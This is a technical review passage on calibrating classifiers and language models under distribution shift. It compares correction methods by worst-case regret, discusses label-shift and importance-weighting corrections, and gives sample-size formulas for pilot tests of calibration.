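
### Corrections and probes on new tasks

Simple corrections fitted on one task behave much the same in language models as on images. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a harder counterpart. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSM-Hard, but those fitted on GSM-Hard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K. An overconfident model would produce this pattern, as in the blurred-camera example. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a calibrator built on token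 probabilities had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed.

Probes and classifiers can use more information than the model's stated confidence, but what they learn seems partly specific to the subject. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over fairly well between datasets in one domain, but not consistently between factual questions and mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure across domains.

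Broader training data may help. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained one predictor on answers to many benchmarks, leaving out five at a time. Its AUROC was 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones. These figures don't show whether the predictor stayed calibrated.

Few of these studies also recalibrate the model that was trained for calibration. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR's raw stated confidence with a classifier fitted to the ordinary model, so it is unclear whether RLCR would keep its lead if its confidence were also corrected. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applied four standard corrections to models already trained for better confidence and found that the gains from training and correction were not consistently additive.

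### A new task is seldom a pure covariate shift

For a fixed model and marking scheme, the chance of a right answer to a given question doesn't depend on which dataset contains it. In that narrow sense, moving from mathematics to trivia is a covariate shift, and the expectation consistency condition still applies. But the two sets share no questions, so they fail the coverage requirement that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives for reweighting. The change is also larger than adding fog to a photograph, which still shows the same kind of object.

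The grading method often changes as well. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match and TriviaQA with another language model as judge. In one of their examples, the recorded answer is "Lithuanian-born French" and the model answers "French" with 40% confidence. Exact match counts this as wrong, but a lenient judge might accept it. The same answer to the same question would then have a different label, which cannot happen under covariate shift. A model calibrated under exact match would therefore look underconfident under the lenient judge.

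## Choosing a method when none is best everywhere

An engineer has to choose a method before the shift occurs, often based only on published results from other datasets. There are several reasonable rules for using such results, and they can lead to different choices. A small example is the tests by Kalampalikis and colleagues, which cover three methods (label smoothing, temperature scaling and matrix scaling) and three shifted datasets.

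One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. Label smoothing dominates temperature scaling on ECE under shift. Neither label smoothing nor matrix scaling dominates the other, because matrix scaling is better on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but much worse on CIFAR-100. These two methods form the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method dominates. Temperature scaling rejoins the front if tests on familiar images are included, because its ECE on ordinary SVHN digits was less than 0.04, compared with 0.071 for label smoothing.

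To get from a front to a single choice, one has to weigh the tests against each other. Regret is the amount by which a method falls short of the best available method on the same data. With $E(m,d)$ for the ECE of method $m$ on dataset $d$, the worst-case regret is

$$\max_d\Bigl[E(m,d)-\min_{m'}E(m',d)\Bigr].$$

The table gives regret in points, where one point is 0.01 of ECE.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Worst-case regret | Average ECE |
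|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 10.7 | 3.8 | 0 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.0 | 8.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 27.7 |
| Matrix scaling | 0 | 0 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 32.3 |

Matrix scaling wins two of the three datasets but has by far the largest worst-case regret. Each rule makes its own assumption about the shift to come:

| Rule | Assumption about the coming shift | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
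| Dominance | It resembles one of the tests | Excludes only temperature scaling |
| Average ECE | Each tested shift is equally likely, and a point of ECE costs the same everywhere | Label smoothing |
| Win rate | Each tested shift is equally likely, and only the order of the methods matters | Label smoothing and matrix scaling tie |
| Worst-case ECE | The most damaging tested shift will occur | Label smoothing, by 1.3 points |
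| Worst-case regret | Any tested shift may occur, with unknown probability | Label smoothing, by 9.1 points |

Berta and colleagues base their main rankings on win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats, averaged over the tests. Win rate ignores how much a method wins or loses by, so they also report absolute improvements.

The average is sensitive to how often each kind of task occurs. If tasks like SVHN and tasks like CIFAR-10 are equally common, matrix scaling has a lower expected ECE than label smoothing only when tasks like CIFAR-100 make up less than about 12% of the total.

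### Worst-case error and worst-case regret

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows why worst-case error can be misleading. Suppose someone must use one estimate for two quantities, one that is always 0.1 and one that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. An estimate of 0.3 has expected squared errors of 0.04 and 0.29, and an estimate of 0.6 has 0.25 and 0.26. The estimate of 0.6 has the lower worst-case error, although 0.25 of the error on the random quantity is noise that no estimate can remove. Regret is how much an estimate's error exceeds that of the better of the two estimates for the same quantity. The worst-case regret is 0.03 for the estimate of 0.3 and 0.21 for the estimate of 0.6.

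The same thing can happen with the Brier score and NLL when one dataset has much noisier labels than another. Label noise doesn't set a floor on ECE, because a calibrated model has an ECE of zero however noisy the labels are. Regret is still useful for ECE when one shift is hard for every method. For example, label smoothing and temperature scaling both have an ECE of about 0.35 on rotated SVHN digits, which hides the large difference between them on CIFAR-100.

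Regret also has a weakness, as another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples shows. Methods X, Y and Z have errors of 0, 0.50 and 0.51 under one shift, and 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 under another. Their worst-case regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51, so the rule picks Y, although Z is nearly as good under the first shift and far better under the second. Without X, the worst-case regrets of Y and Z are 0.50 and 0.01, and the rule picks Z. Including a method that nobody would use can therefore change which method is chosen, so it is best to discard unacceptable methods before calculating regret.

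### Changing the datasets or the methods

Without CIFAR-100, matrix scaling dominates label smoothing and temperature scaling, with a worst-case regret of 0 compared with 10.7 and 12.0, respectively. Someone with a ten-class task can reasonably leave CIFAR-100 out, because the number of classes and the size of the calibration set are known in advance. The worst case should cover only conditions that are unknown, such as the kind of damage to the images.

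Label smoothing still has the lowest worst-case regret when plain two-stage training, whose worst-case regret is 14.2 points, is added to the three original methods. When the variational version is added, it has the lowest instead, with a regret of zero on SVHN and CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on CIFAR-10, while label smoothing's worst-case regret rises to 14.1. But regret in ECE doesn't include the accuracy that variational two-stage training lost on CIFAR-100.

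The Brier score does count it, and by that measure the worst-case regrets are 0.06 for variational two-stage training, 0.10 for temperature scaling, 0.11 for label smoothing and 0.62 for matrix scaling. Label smoothing no longer has a clear lead over temperature scaling. The order of the three original methods by ECE is more stable across networks. On the Wide ResNet, their worst-case ECE regrets were 6.2, 17.8 and 52.9 points.

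### Which method to use with what is available

Kalampalikis and colleagues didn't test outlier exposure or entropy regularisation, so these regrets don't cover either method. The recommendations below rely mainly on the natural-shift experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, and on the tests of PseudoCal for unlabelled target images.

| What is available | Method | Cost on familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
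| Only the model's outputs | Temperature scaling with about 10% outliers | Worse calibration on five of eight datasets |
| Control of training | Pretrained weights and cross-entropy, then the same correction | The outliers' cost; pretraining itself helps |
| Control of training, but no correction afterwards | Pretrained weights, label smoothing and entropy regularisation | Often worse calibration |
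| Unlabelled target inputs | PseudoCal, or a correction for class frequencies | Underconfidence if the target is harder |
| A few hundred labelled target examples | A temperature fitted on them | Underconfidence if the target is harder |
| Room for an ensemble | Pretrained members, each with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging | Higher ECE on five datasets than with scaling after averaging |

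When only the model's outputs are available, outlier exposure still works if someone can run the model on the outliers. Probabilities are enough if the logits aren't available. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and that constant cancels in the softmax, so temperature scaling gives the same result apart from rounding. If nobody can run the model on new images, plain temperature scaling is the fallback. When the fitted temperature is below 1 and a large fall in accuracy is likely, keeping the raw probabilities may be safer, though they will be underconfident on familiar inputs.

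**Control of training.** Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend a slower final layer as a default. It did well on familiar images, but when it is added to the three original methods, its worst-case regret under shift is about 13 points, slightly more than label smoothing's. Training aimed at shift doesn't always harm calibration on familiar data. With a ResNet-50 and temperature scaling in both cases, the method proposed in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* had an ECE of 0.007 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.011 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal, at 0.025 and 0.023.

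**Unlabelled target inputs.** The right correction depends on what has changed. PseudoCal suits a change in the images themselves. If a clinic uses the same scanner but sees more ill patients, the class frequencies need correcting instead. Moreo describes a method from 2002 that estimates the new frequencies $\pi_t$ from unlabelled data. It starts from the source frequencies $\pi_s$ and repeats two steps until they settle:

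$$\hat p_t(k\mid x)\propto \hat p_s(k\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(k)}{\pi_s(k)},\qquad \pi_t(k)\leftarrow\text{average of }\hat p_t(k\mid x)\text{ over the target inputs.}$$

The probabilities $\hat p_s$ must be calibrated on the source first. LasCal, a newer method that Moreo also covers, fits a temperature under the same assumption about class frequencies.

Importance weighting is harder to recommend because large weights make it unstable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a common remedy, which is to raise the weights to a power below 1. In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration images, taking the square root of the weights increases the effective sample size from 18 to about 340, but the hard images then carry 15% of the total weight instead of the correct 75%. A poor result from weighting doesn't prove that the label probabilities have changed. *When Accuracy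 Gaps Fail to Certify* treats such a change as a separate hypothesis, since the estimated weights may be bad.

A correction fitted on even a few **labelled target examples** can beat one fitted on the source. In the blurred-camera example, the old temperature left the network overconfident by 13 points. Every blurred image has the same confidence, so fitting a new temperature sets that confidence to the accuracy in the labelled sample. With 100 labelled images, the sample accuracy would differ from the true accuracy of 0.65 by about 4 points on average. But the new temperature, about 3.5, would leave the network underconfident by about 15 points on sharp images, so a camera that produces both kinds needs two temperatures and some way to tell the images apart.

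An ensemble of three members needs roughly three times the computing power of a single model, and outliers shouldn't be added. If labelled target examples are available, fitting one temperature after averaging may be better, because the ensemble no longer needs a margin against a fall in accuracy.

### Running a pilot

A random split puts images from every hospital and scanner on both sides, so it doesn't test how a method performs on a new hospital or scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues instead held out whole domains, such as all the images from a given scanner or hospital.

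Someone with labelled data from four hospitals could train on three, fit the correction on images set aside from those three, and score the corrected model on the fourth. Repeating this with each hospital left out gives four results per pipeline, enough for a small regret table. The held-out hospital's data must not influence the temperature, the number of outliers or the strength of any penalty. Even with thousands of images from each hospital, four results are weak evidence of how a pipeline would perform at a fifth hospital with a new type of scanner.

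The candidates should be complete pipelines, including the ordinary network with no correction. The main score should be the Brier score or NLL, with ECE as a secondary score, as in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. The pilot should also report accuracy and average confidence to help separate better calibration from better recognition.

### How many labelled examples are enough

Suppose the aim is to detect a gap of 5 points between average confidence and accuracy on the target. Each labelled example gives one difference, its confidence minus 1 if the prediction is right or minus 0 if it is wrong. The average of these differences estimates the gap. The number of examples needed is about

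$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{g^2},$$

where $g$ is the gap to detect and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. If every prediction has the same confidence, the variance is $a(1-a)$ for an accuracy of $a$. At 80% accuracy, this gives $7.85\times0.16/0.0025\approx 503$.

| Accuracy on the target | Examples for a 5-point gap | Examples for a 10-point gap |
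|---|---|---|
| 50% | 785 | 197 |
| 65% | 715 | 179 |
| 80% | 503 | 126 |
| 90% | 283 | 71 |

At 80% accuracy, about 246 examples give a margin of error of 5 points, but a test of that size would miss a real 5-point gap half the time. One held-out scanner in EMBED, the mammogram dataset, supplied only 498 images, so a test set can be barely large enough even if every image is labelled.

A model needs slightly fewer examples when its confidence tracks difficulty. For an equal mix of the easy and hard inputs from the earlier example, the split model needs about 463 examples and the pooled model 589. Repeated images of the same patient increase the number needed. Four images per patient, with a correlation of 0.3 between their differences, multiply it by $1+3\times0.3=1.9$, from 503 to about 956. The sample also has to be random, because if doctors label only the scans that worry them, the average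 gap will be wrong for the rest.

This calculation covers only the overall gap. Checking five confidence levels separately would take several hundred examples at each.

### A simple default or a choice for each dataset

The argument for a default is partly statistical. If ten equally good pipelines have pilot scores that vary independently with a standard error of 2 points, the top scorer will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. Scoring all ten on the same images reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, and a fair estimate for the winner requires a domain that wasn't used in the selection. Familiar data can't replace that domain, because pipelines that rank well on familiar data often rank differently under shift. Choosing among methods may also bring little benefit. For binary classification of tabular data with classical models, Berta and colleagues found that no correction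 consistently improved on the model's own probabilities.

However, a default can perform badly. Plain temperature scaling, the most common default, had an ECE at least 8.6 points higher than the best of the three methods on every dataset in the regret example. Some bad choices, such as matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, are also easy to spot without target data. A rule of using matrix scaling unless it lowers held-out accuracy, and label smoothing if it does, would have had zero regret among the three methods on both networks. But this rule was made with the results already known, so it would need a test on new datasets.

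For a single image classifier with no target data, temperature scaling with outliers is the best-supported default. Another pipeline should replace it only if, in a pilot, that pipeline has a better Brier score or NLL on most held-out domains and no large regret on any. A few hundred labelled target examples are usually better used to fit a new temperature than to rank ten pipelines.
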